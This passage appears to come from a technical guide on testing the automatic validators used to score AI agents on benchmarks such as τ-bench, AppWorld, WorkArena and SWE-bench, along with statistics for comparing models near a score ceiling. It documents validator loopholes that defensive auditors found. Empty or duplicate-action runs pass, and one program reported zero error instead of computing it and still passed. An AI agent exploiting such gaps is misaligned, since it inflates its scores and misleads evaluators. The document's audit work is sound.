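The program that applies the rules also has to handle mistakes in the task files. If a task names a rule that the *CXBench* grader doesn't support, such as the misspelled `confirmation_before_sumbit`, the grader raises an error. If it recorded a fail instead, every model would fail the task, and the task would look very hard. If it skipped the unknown rule, agents could submit without confirmation and pass. Either result would be misleading about the agents, so the program should stop until someone corrects the file. Khurdi found a similar weakness in the software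 beneath AgentRelBench, which would silently drop a check if its configuration named the wrong server. None of the 76 checks had that mistake, but the program now tests for it.

### Checks on text

Some requirements concern the text that an agent writes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an early benchmark for these requirements. Its 541 prompts cover 25 kinds of "verifiable instructions" that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, avoiding commas, or mentioning a keyword at least three times. IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 kinds, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

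Even these instructions produced false fails. If a prompt tells the model to end an e-mail with "P.S. I do like the cake", the model may bold the sentence, and the asterisks that mark bold type prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported a loose score beside the strict one. The loose check tries eight versions of each response, keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. The loose check can also create false passes, because a response that exceeds its word limit may fit once the check removes a line.

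It is usually better to decide for each check which variations are harmless. Bold type is harmless in a postscript on a web page, but a check on a text message from the shop should reject it because the customer would see the asterisks.

Counting words also takes some care. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the complete output at spaces and counts the pieces. By that rule, a dash with a space on either side is a word, and headings add to the total. The rule is transparent, but a reader might count differently. It also doesn't work in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which tests models in Chinese and English, has rules that account for such differences.

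Zhan and colleagues found that scores can depend heavily on how a task states the requirement. They changed only the instruction, keeping the tasks, target lengths and counting rule fixed. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time when told to "Answer using exactly N words", with a number in place of N, and 28.9% of the time when told to "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

Negative wording is only part of the explanation. In a comparison of nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. When the task was to return JSON, a strict format for structured data, the "avoid" wording gave the best result, 20.6% compared with 13.1%.

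Misleading instructions can't fully explain the differences either. Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" demands exactly N words, but the models still complied 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain instruction. The wording also changed how the models ranked. Under "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order switched places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. The instructions differed in length, grammar and emphasis at once, so the experiment can't fully separate the causes.

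A fixed rule therefore gives a repeatable verdict on each output but does not guarantee a stable comparison between models. If exact counting is the skill under test, the builder should use several wordings and report the worst result beside the average. If the limit only serves a practical purpose, a range is safer. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the "avoid" wording lowered six models' scores by only 8.8 points. For the shop's text messages, the instruction could say "at most 160 characters, including spaces", and the program should count the same way.

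### Labels that claim more than the rule measured

A trace rule can work as intended and still have a name that misleads readers. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested this in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* by giving agents arithmetic problems and a faulty calculator. The calculator returned a plausible wrong number, such as 29 instead of 30, on about 15% of calls. The researchers knew the true values, so they could compare what the calculator returned, what the model did next and which labels the automatic rules assigned. They collected up to 1,000 traces from each of eight models.

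One rule labeled a trace "verified" if the agent sent the calculator the same expression again in a later step. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without mentioning the error. Its final answer was correct. The rule counted the trace as unverified because the model had not repeated the call, even though it had corrected the calculator's result.

Such silent corrections made up 10% of cases for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85% for Mistral Large 3, counting only cases where the trace showed whether the wrong number had affected later steps. The percentages are approximate because a keyword rule determined whether the model had mentioned the error. Two people checked a sample of the cases the rule flagged, and one agreed with 75% and the other with 87%.

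The "verified" rule also credited models with checks they hadn't made. One of the researchers reviewed 90 traces from a smaller pilot study and agreed with the rule on 67 of the 81 labels that could be compared (83%). But the reviewer had marked 75 of the 81 as unverified, which makes chance agreement likely, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule had counted a repeated call that the reviewer didn't consider a check, often because the model was stuck in a loop.

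The reviewer chose the traces and could see the automatic labels, so this is not an unbiased sample. Two other people then labeled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any labels. One person's kappa with the rule was 0.28 and the other's was −0.18, and their kappa with each other was only 0.29. If people can't agree on whether an agent verified a result, a better rule won't settle it. But a program can establish that the agent repeated a calculation, and the label should describe only that. Likewise, the shop's check should be named "opened the order before the refund", not "reviewed the order".

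### What to save with each verdict

Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing several facts beside every automatic label. Adapted to the shop, the record of one failed check could look like this:

```
run:           shop-0147
check:         one_refund_on_order_1057
rule version:  3
applies:       yes
verdict:       fail
evidence:      refunds rows 88 and 91, both $25.00;
               trace events 14 and 19
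run cut off:   no
human review:  none
```

The record includes the rule version because a revised rule can change the results even when the agents haven't changed. After the pilot review, Adeniji and colleagues improved their rule for tracing whether a wrong number had spread, and the number of undecided cases on the same Nemotron traces fell from 56 of 155 to 6. Anyone comparing scores from before and after that revision would need to know about it.

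The record should include what the agent saw as well as what happened, because the two can differ. In the software underlying AgentRelBench, when a tool call failed, the agent received an empty result while the log stored the full error message. Someone reading only the log might conclude that the agent had ignored an error it never received.

The "applies" field marks rules that had nothing to test, such as the refund procedure in a run without refunds. The field for cut-off runs records whether the agent stopped on its own or hit a limit on time, steps or tokens.

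Human corrections should be stored beside the automatic verdict and never overwrite it. If a reviewer decides that a fail was wrong, keeping both verdicts shows the builder that the rule needs work and makes it possible to count later how often each rule gave a wrong verdict. Readers also need both verdicts because they may disagree with the reviewer.

### Failed runs and invalid runs

A run fails when the agent had a fair chance and did not meet the requirements. It is invalid when something outside the agent prevented a fair test or destroyed the evidence. If the program records both as fails, a model on an unreliable server will seem less capable than it is.

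This happened on a large scale in a second experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, in which agents answered chemistry questions using search and data tools. The server for gpt-oss-20b sometimes returned the model's tool calls as plain text, which ended the run. With those runs counted as wrong, the model scored 52% when none of the tools were faulty. On the runs the server handled correctly, it scored 97%.

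The higher figure also needs caution because it covers only 53% of the runs. The server tended to break down when the model requested several pieces of data at once, so the questions in the remaining runs may have been easier than average. A score that leaves out invalid runs should come with the share of runs it covers.

The builder should decide how to treat each kind of interruption before seeing any results. For the refund task, the decisions could be these:

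| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds one order, reports success and stops | Fail |
| The agent reaches the step limit before the second refund | Fail, marked as cut off |
| The model's server breaks down before the agent's first action | Invalid |
| The server breaks down after the agent has refunded order 1057 twice | Fail for the duplicate refund, no verdict on the messages |
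| The software deletes the sandbox before saving the final state | Invalid |

Reaching the step limit counts against the agent here because the limit is part of the task, but it is still useful to mark the runs that reach it. In the arithmetic experiment, Nemotron 3 Ultra answered 83.1% of all problems correctly, and 95.3% of those for which it gave an answer. The first figure is what a user would get under that limit. The gap between the two suggests that the model's main difficulty was finishing.

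An agent can do harm before a run breaks down, so Khurdi counts a run as damaging if the agent made an unauthorized change before the error. AgentRelBench gives no verdict if the final copy of the database is missing. It also checks that the agent has tools before the run begins, because an agent whose list of tools failed to load could do nothing, and its record would look like that of an agent that had given up.

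Sometimes a reason to invalidate runs emerges only after they have finished. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They later found in the logs that one scaffold for τ-bench had a data leak, and removed it from their analysis. They could detect the leak because they had kept complete traces rather than only the final scores.

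Invalid runs usually need repeating, and the rule for repeating them must not depend on how well the agent was doing. The software beneath AgentRelBench originally restarted a run up to five times after any error and kept only the last attempt. An agent that made a forbidden change and then crashed could start over, and the results would omit its first attempt. Khurdi limited each run to one attempt. A builder who allows repeats should archive every attempt, with the reason for each restart.

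## Testing a validator before trusting it

A validator can contain bugs, and the builder can find many of them before running a model by grading runs for which the right verdict is already clear. The reference solution must pass, and so must correct runs that reach the goal in another way. An agent that does nothing must fail, as must a correct run of a different task and a correct run with one planted error.

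### Runs with an obvious verdict

The first check is to run the validator on the reference solution, because no other result means much if that solution fails. A failure may come from the setup rather than the validator. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official validators of several benchmarks. On 22 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the supplied solution failed the task's own tests on their machines. Another 11 tasks gave no verdict or did not build. They excluded all 33 rather than report them as defects, because their own environment could have caused the failures. They also graded every run on 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times, and the verdicts changed on two tasks.

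The do-nothing test takes a minute to write and finds serious faults. In τ-bench, an empty agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in its successor, τ²-bench, where an empty run passes the database comparison on 24 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On 23 of those, the comparison is the only check, so the empty run gets full marks. To repair such a task, the builder has to require evidence that only a working agent would leave, such as a ticket lookup in the trace and a refusal sent to the customer.

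Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Another covers whether the verdict indicates success, and a third covers reporting. For validators that compare states, the checklist includes checking whether the expected result contains every state a correct run could reach, and whether the comparison covers records the task should leave alone. Zhu and colleagues also recommend an automatic reference solver and a close look at odd pilot results, such as agents that fail only the easy tasks.

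Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the verdicts of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. Using the checklist during the development of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points.

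In the wrong-task test, the builder gives this task's validator a correct run of a similar task. In the shop, that could be a run that correctly refunds orders 1042 and 1058. A validator that only checks that there are two new refunds would pass it. The best choice is a task that differs in one detail, because a validator can reject an unrelated run for many reasons. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tried 118 pairs of tasks that differed in a single detail, such as an amount or a recipient. The validators rejected the wrong-task run in all of them, and in 2,571 less similar pairs.

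### Planting one error at a time

In mutation testing, software engineers check the quality of their tests by planting small faults in a program and seeing whether the tests fail. To test a validator, the builder plants the faults in a correct run. Each edited run should contain only one error, so that if the validator passes it, the builder can tell which check is missing.

The table shows eight planted errors for the refund task. The simple validator only looks for a $40.00 refund on order 1041 and a $25.00 refund on order 1057. The strict one compares the whole database with the list of expected changes.

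| Planted error | Simple validator | Strict validator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Rejects | Rejects |
| Order 1057 gets no refund | Rejects | Rejects |
| Order 1041 gets $400.00 instead of $40.00 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Order 1057 gets a second $25.00 refund | Accepts | Rejects |
| The refund on order 1041 goes to another customer's card | Accepts | Rejects |
| One customer gets no message | Accepts | Rejects |
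| One customer gets two messages | Accepts | Rejects |
| The agent also cancels order 1060 | Accepts | Rejects |

The simple validator rejects three of the eight errors. The strict one rejects all eight, but it may also reject correct work. Suppose the shop's software lets an agent refund the goods and the delivery charge separately. An agent that refunds $35.00 and then $5.00 on order 1041 has refunded it in full, but the strict validator fails the run because it requires a single row of $40.00.

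The builder can fix this by adding up the new refunds on each order. The duplicate on order 1057 still fails because its total is $50.00. A careless fix might add up the amounts without checking the cards, which would let the wrong-card error pass. The builder should therefore regrade all the test runs after every change to the validator.

The collection of test runs may have gaps. To find them, Zhang and colleagues delete one check from a validator and see if the verdict on any run changes. If no verdict changes, no run tests that check. In the shop, deleting the card check should make the wrong-card run pass.

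A program can generate many of the edits. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues created what they call near-misses by removing one step from each reference solution or changing one value to a neighboring one. They also created variants that should pass by adding harmless actions, such as an extra lookup. The official validators gave the right verdict on every run for 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 33, the validators rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and they caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. No validator rejected a harmless variant, but an extra lookup is a much easier test than a different way of doing the task.

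A planted error can leave a result that still meets the task's requirements, so someone has to examine every unexpected pass before calling it a fault in the validator. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues cut the reference scripts short or corrupted their output files, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. Of those 44, 34 still met every requirement. In some cases the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other ten were false passes, spread over six tasks.

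### Extra changes in AppWorld and WorkArena

Abrich's audit shows how a validator can check the requested work thoroughly and still miss unrequested changes. It covered 48 tasks from AppWorld (three variants of each of 16 templates) and 39 from WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich wrote errors into solutions by hand and ran each edited solution through the benchmark's normal actions. Separate code inspected the stored data before the official validator graded the run. A pass counted as false only if this inspection confirmed the damage.

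The two validators rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work. The other nine were harmless because the field that Abrich had left out already contained the requested value by default.

But the tests for two AppWorld tasks missed duplicate actions. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The tests matched each new request to an expected share by its recipient, which merged the duplicate with the original, and no test counted the requests. The same thing happened in the other task when an agent added a song to a music queue twice. The tests accepted the duplicate in all three variants of both tasks, for a total of six false passes.

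Another 33 runs with a repeated action passed, but the repeat added no records, so those passes are not evidence of a fault in the tests. Repeating the last action created extra data in only five of the 16 templates, and the tests caught it in three of those five.

The fix added one check to each template. The payment task now required exactly one new request for each coworker who owed money, and the music task required the queue to grow by the requested number of songs. The revised tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs, as well as all 13 archived agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the tests detected. The added checks count records, so they catch duplicates but do not enforce the whole frame condition.

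WorkArena checks for unrequested changes to a form with a script in the web page, which sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag usually disappears before the validator reads it. Abrich filled in one extra field on otherwise correct forms and called the validator once after submission. The validator passed all 36 runs, although the unwanted value was in the saved record every time.

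BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, calls the validator after every step, so it might catch the flag in time. Abrich tested this with 12 fields. The validator caught all 12 runs in which the extra field came first, and the four in which the last entry was an extra choice from a drop-down menu. It missed all eight in which the last entry was an extra text field or a link to another record, probably because a browser reports a change to such a field only when the cursor leaves it, which here happened on the click that submitted the form. A repaired copy that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

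The audit proves that these gaps exist but does not show how often agents make the errors that validators miss, because Abrich designed the errors after reading the validators' source code. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change was a repeat of the last action, so the audit did not test other side effects there. In WorkArena, only 36 of the 84 planned comparisons gave a usable result, and those came from two of the four forms. Variants of one template also nearly always get the same verdict, so the six duplicates are closer to two findings than to six.

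Real agents repeat payment requests. Among 249 archived AppWorld runs that had created a payment request, Abrich found 29 that repeated one. All 29 runs failed, and they came from other tasks, so they show that the mistake occurs naturally but not that it has raised any agent's score.

The code that delivers planted errors needs testing too. In an earlier version of the audit, a bug in Abrich's script overwrote the serial number that the validator expected, and nine hardware forms passed only because of it.

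Gaps like these can contribute to a ceiling and also affect training. Three published methods compute a model's training reward from AppWorld's tests, so a run with the duplicate request would earn the maximum reward. Abrich did not train a model to see if this makes duplicates more common.

### Correct work that validators reject

To test for false fails, the builder needs correct runs that differ from the reference solution. Colleagues who have not seen that solution can write some. Runs by capable models that the validator rejected are another good source, because some may be correct.

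In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 archived runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts to be wrong (15.3%, 95% CI 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had done the task correctly in 16 of these cases, and the task itself was broken in the other seven. For example, one task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

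WebArena, which tests web browsing, rejected correct work in five of 23 runs, including a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld, which tests desktop software, did so in eight of 57, often because the agent had found a valid solution the checker did not allow for. Dong and colleagues found no mistakes in 24 WorkArena fail verdicts, but WorkArena accepted all 36 of Abrich's extra-field runs. A validator can be right whenever it rejects a run and still accept wrong ones, so the builder has to test its passes and fails separately. Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes.

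The 15.3% depends on judgments that people found difficult. Two models labeled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labeled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the annotator. Both models also found fewer false fails without screenshots, with one finding eight instead of 14 and the other six instead of ten.

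Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a suite of 23 software tasks. Ten ask an agent to revive old scientific software that no longer runs, and 13 ask it to build an engineering or business program from a specification. While building and auditing the suite, they logged 28 defects in its validators. Of these, 24 caused false fails, where a validator rejected correct work, and two caused a validator to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

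Some thresholds were impossible to reach with the method the task prescribed. Running the reference solution had not revealed this, because the reference and the grading formula could share the same assumptions. Liu and colleagues then solved every case by the prescribed method and measured the error. They found that four tolerances were too tight, and they removed one case.

Agreement between models exposed other defects. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor the specification didn't define. But models can share a mistake, so agreement is only a reason to investigate. In another case, four programs agreed on a figure that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The data-generation code had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring its area, but the grading code had not.

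A reference program that generates its own expected answers will always match them, even when they are wrong. One timing error went undetected until three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference. Liu and colleagues recommend working out some answers by hand and keeping them with the validator. In the shop, the builder could calculate the average delivery delay for three orders on paper.

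The two false passes had simpler causes. One rule required success on only 90% of the cases, so 12 correct circuit designs out of 13 earned full marks even when the validator had proved the last one wrong. The other fault was in a task to build a fluid-flow simulator. A 134-line program copied formulas from the specification instead of simulating the flow, and it reported its error as zero. The validator accepted that figure without calculating the error itself. After Liu and colleagues renamed one output field, the program passed every check. They withdrew an earlier claim that passing the task showed skill at numerical simulation.

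Their count of 24 false fails and two false passes does not mean that validators are usually too strict, because people tend to investigate when a good model fails and move on when it passes. Zhang and colleagues looked for both kinds of fault in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate validator for each task. One model read the source code of 82 validators and reported suspected faults, and a second tried to refute them. Of the 158 suspected faults that survived, 91 made a validator too lenient and only 29 made it too strict. Running solutions confirmed a fault in 27 of the 82 tasks. One validator gave full marks to a file that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer".

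Coding benchmarks can wrongly reject some solutions and wrongly accept others. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found tests that reject correct fixes. In DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks, Zhang and colleagues found that the reference fix still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks after one block of its changes was removed. The SWE-ABS project strengthens SWE-bench's tests to try to stop them from accepting faulty fixes.

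### Validators that models write or that face new data

A builder with hundreds of tasks may want a model to write the validators. The Veritas system does this by giving a coding agent a list of the evidence the validator will see, a library of rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing checks. On τ²-bench, its validators agreed with the official verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model. Both figures count a missing verdict as an error.

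Veritas's validators were often too strict. On Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, even though the model had delivered a working validator for nearly every task. Veritas writes its validators without access to the reference solution. A builder who has one can test each validator against it first, which would immediately catch more than half of the validators here.

A validator that works on one set of starting data may fail on another. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models write validators for one starting state, then changed the data but kept the instruction. In one task, the agent must assign an item called Plot B3 to a colleague and keep the item's initial status, which was "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in the changed data. One validator had "Active" hard-coded, so on the changed data it rejected a correct run and accepted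 one that wrongly set the status to "Active".

Most of the validators still worked after the data changed. Of 96 written by the model DeepSeek Flash, 89 graded every run correctly on the original data and 83 did so on the changed data. Ning and colleagues then added a run that repeated a decision that was correct for the original data but wrong for the changed data. With that run included, 82 made no mistakes. The corresponding figures for validators written by DeepSeek Pro were 83, 81 and 79.

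The same test works for the refund task. The builder changes the price of order 1041 to $60 and grades two runs, one that refunds $60.00 and one that still refunds $40.00. A validator with $40.00 in its code gets both wrong, while one that reads the price from the "before" copy gets both right.

Validators that made mistakes in these tests also tended to do worse in use. Ning and colleagues had agents continue from two saved points in a task, with a validator deciding when the work was ready to deliver. Both results were correct in 32 of the 33 cases where the validator had passed every test on the changed data, but in only one of the 11 cases where it had made at least one mistake. All the validators and agents in this experiment came from the two DeepSeek models, so the link may be weaker with other models.

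Data can also change during a run. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), for example, a clinic moves an appointment after the agent has seen the original location. Before any model attempts the task, scripts check that the change happens at the right moment and affects nothing else. One script must then complete the task to show that it is still solvable. Deliberately limited scripts check that the task can expose the weakness it targets, such as relying on the old location. If a check cannot run, the system records a separate type of error, not a pass.

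### From validator errors to scores

The two kinds of validator error distort a model's score in a predictable way. Let t be the true success rate, a the share of correct runs that the validator rejects, and b the share of wrong runs that it accepts. The observed success rate is:

```
observed rate = t(1 - a) + (1 - t)b
```

Suppose the validator fails 5% of correct runs (a = 0.05) and passes 20% of wrong runs (b = 0.20). A model with a true success rate of 90% then scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%, where the first term is the correct runs that pass and the second is the wrong runs that pass. A model with a true rate of 95% scores 91.25%. A perfect model scores 95%, and no model can exceed that. The missing five points are the validator's false fails, so improving the model cannot recover them.

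The gap between the first two models has shrunk from 5 points to 3.75. Because the gap is smaller and the scores are noisier, the builder would need about two and a half times as many independent runs to detect it.

False fails cause most of the error in strong models' scores, while false passes cause most of it in weak models' scores. Suppose a validator rejects 5% of correct runs and accepts 20% of incorrect ones. If 95% of a model's runs are correct, the validator wrongly rejects 4.75% of all runs and wrongly accepts 1%. If only 10% are correct, it wrongly rejects 0.5% and wrongly accepts 18%, so the model scores 27.5%.

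The formula can correct a model's score only if a and b are known for that model. For example, two models might each complete 90% of their runs correctly and be tested with a simple refund validator that has no false fails. The first model's failures are all missing refunds, which the validator catches, and the second model's are all duplicate refunds, which it misses. The validator scores the first model at 90% and the second at 100%, although they are equally reliable.

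Planted errors can't be used to estimate b, the share of real failures that the validator misses, because they aren't a sample of the mistakes that agents naturally make. The simple validator accepted five of the eight planted errors, or 62.5%, but b depends on how often each kind of error occurs in real failures. If 80 of every 100 real failures involve a missing or incorrect refund, which the validator catches, and the other 20 are errors it misses, b is 20%. If the split is 50 to 50, b is 50%. Planting ten more kinds of error would change the 62.5% figure without affecting b.

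The result also depends on who plants the errors. Kadu and colleagues tested their grading system on deliberately corrupted records of runs. It accepted none of the 26 that someone had designed from the written rules alone, but caught only 25 of 39 from an outside source. That was still much better than simple log checks, which caught four of the 39. However, the first result alone would have made the system look nearly perfect.

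To estimate a and b, people have to grade real runs, both those the validator passed and those it failed, without seeing its verdicts. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, with the same true rate of 90% and the same error rates as before. The validator passes 875 runs, of which 20 are wrong, and fails 125, of which 45 are correct. More than a third of its fail verdicts are mistaken, even though it rejects only 5% of correct runs. Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of fail verdicts were mistaken, but this is a share of fail verdicts rather than of correct runs, so it is not a value for a.

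The 125 fails are few enough to read in full. The false passes are much harder to find, because a random sample of 50 passes has about a 31% chance of containing none of the 20 false passes. The builder is more likely to find some by first reading the passes with unusual records, such as repeated calls that change data or changes that the reference solution did not make. Those runs can reveal which mistakes the validator misses, but the builder still needs the random sample to estimate how common they are.

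## Measuring whether the checks have reached a ceiling

Once a validator has given the right verdicts on runs with known answers, the builder can use it to score real models. If they all score close to 100%, the next step is to check whether the suite can still distinguish between them. This takes a few calculations on a table of verdicts with one row per model and one column per task.

### Why easy tasks carry little information

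Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, relates a test-taker's chance of passing a task to ability and difficulty. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use its simplest form to test language models. If every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply, the probability p of a pass depends only on ability minus difficulty:

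```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))
```

A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. A model 3.9 units above it passes 98% of the time. Three steps show what this means for precision:

1. A small rise in ability raises p by p(1 - p) times that rise. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0196 when p is 0.98.
2. Over n tasks of the same difficulty, chance moves the observed pass rate by a standard error of √(p(1 - p)/n).
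3. Dividing this error by the multiplier from step 1 converts it into an error in ability, which is 1/√(n × p(1 - p)).

Each task therefore adds p(1 - p), called its Fisher information, to the total under the square root. Measuring ability with a standard error of 0.5 requires a total of 4, which takes 16 tasks at p = 0.5 and 204 at p = 0.98, about 13 times as many.

In the invented shop, the 50 refund tasks have a 98% pass rate and measure ability with a standard error of 1.0. The 50 incident tasks have a 44% pass rate and measure it with a standard error of 0.28. The refund suite would need about 630 tasks to be as precise.

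*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that a task that nearly every model fails is as uninformative as one that nearly every model passes, because a task is most informative when its outcome is most uncertain.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark provided 2.3 times as much information about a median submission as about one in the top ten. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a small minority of questions on three safety benchmarks provided most of the information about a median model, while a fourth benchmark's information was spread more evenly across its questions.

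The exact amounts depend on the statistical model. Some tasks separate AI models more sharply than others, and a single number may not describe a model's ability at every kind of work. Treating an estimated difficulty as exact can also exaggerate the loss of information. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that information fell almost to zero for many tasks at the extremes of ability, but that averaging over the plausible difficulties of each task largely avoided this.

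As the pass rate nears 100%, its standard error shrinks, but it also responds less to ability. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 7 percentage points at a 50% pass rate and only 2 points at 98%. One extra unit of ability raises a 50% pass rate to 73%, but a 98% pass rate only to 99.25%. Fifty tasks are far too few to detect the second improvement, though it still matters to a shop with 10,000 refunds because it cuts the failures from 200 to 75.

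### What a perfect score allows

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model passes 50 of 50 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses this case to show why the formula is unsuitable for small benchmarks. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same problem because every resample contains only passes.

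The lower limit of an exact interval is instead the lowest true pass rate that could plausibly produce 50 passes in a row. A model with a true pass rate of r passes all 50 tasks with probability r^50. That probability falls to 2.5%, the usual cutoff for one end of a 95% interval, when r is 0.929. So 50 of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93%, or about one failure in every 14 tasks. A perfect score on 100 tasks raises the lower limit to 96.4%, and a perfect score on 500 raises it to 99.3%.

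Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for everyday use, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For 50 passes out of 50, the Wilson interval's lower limit is 92.9%, nearly the same as the exact interval's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on real evaluation data. With 15 pass-or-fail items, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 85.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it 96.1% of the time.

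All of these intervals assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 50 refund tasks are five variants of each of ten templates, and a model always passes or fails all five variants together. The perfect score is then equivalent to 10 of 10, and the exact lower limit falls to 69%. Running each of the 50 tasks ten times doesn't produce 500 independent tasks either. The repeats measure how consistent the model is on those tasks, but not how it would do on others. The intervals also ignore validator errors, so a false pass counts as a success.

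### Comparing models on the same tasks

Separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare two models here, because both attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one passes and the other fails. It checks whether one model passes more of these than chance would explain.

Suppose model F passes 70 of 100 tasks and model G passes 60. The conclusion depends on how much their results overlap:

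| | F alone passes | G alone passes | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same tasks | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| More varied tasks | 25 | 15 | 0.15 |

Only the first result is significant at the 5% level. An unpaired test uses only the totals, 70% and 60%, and finds no significant difference in either case.

The same test shows how poorly a suite distinguishes models at the ceiling. If one model passes everything, every disagreement is a task the other model failed. Five failures give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. So on 50 tasks with one run each, the suite can separate a perfect model only from models that score 88% or less, at the 0.05 level. Models A and E disagree on two tasks in the refund suite, which gives a p-value of 0.5.

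A builder can work out the necessary number of tasks in advance. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for pass-or-fail results, comes to:

```
tasks needed = (2.80 / gap)² × (disagreement - gap²)
```

Here "gap" is the difference between the two pass rates, and "disagreement" is the share of tasks that exactly one model passes. The factor 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the 5% significance level. To distinguish a 98% pass rate from a 96% one when the models disagree on 4% of tasks, the builder needs about 780 tasks.

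Kotawala defines the resolution ratio as the number of tasks available divided by the number needed to detect a given gap between models reliably. A ratio below 1 means the suite is too small to do so, even if one test happened to find the gap. In one of Kotawala's examples, two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049, but the ratio was about one half.

Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one. A common shortcut is to multiply the task count from an unpaired calculator by one minus the correlation between the models' results. With three of the five tools Kotawala tried, this gave about half the correct number. For pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, it gave 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

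When each task has several runs, the builder can average each model's scores on each task, then compare the two models task by task. Counting each run as a separate task would overstate the evidence.

### Grouping models into tiers

With more than two models, the builder can report tiers. Liu and colleagues sort the models by score, and the best one leads the first tier. Each later model joins the current tier unless a paired test finds it significantly worse than the tier's leader, in which case it leads a new tier. On the refund suite, all five models fall into one tier.

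The boundaries between tiers are less meaningful than they look. Suppose five models pass 92, 90, 87, 85 and 80 of 100 tasks, and each passes only tasks that the models above it also pass. The smallest significant gap is then six tasks, so the first tier contains the models with 92, 90 and 87 passes, and the second contains those with 85 and 80. The models with 87 and 85 passes are in different tiers although they differ by only two tasks, while those with 92 and 87 share a tier although they differ by five.

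Sharing a tier doesn't prove that models are equally good. To show that they are, the builder has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as two points, and then check that the interval for the difference lies inside that margin. A small suite rarely gives an interval that narrow.

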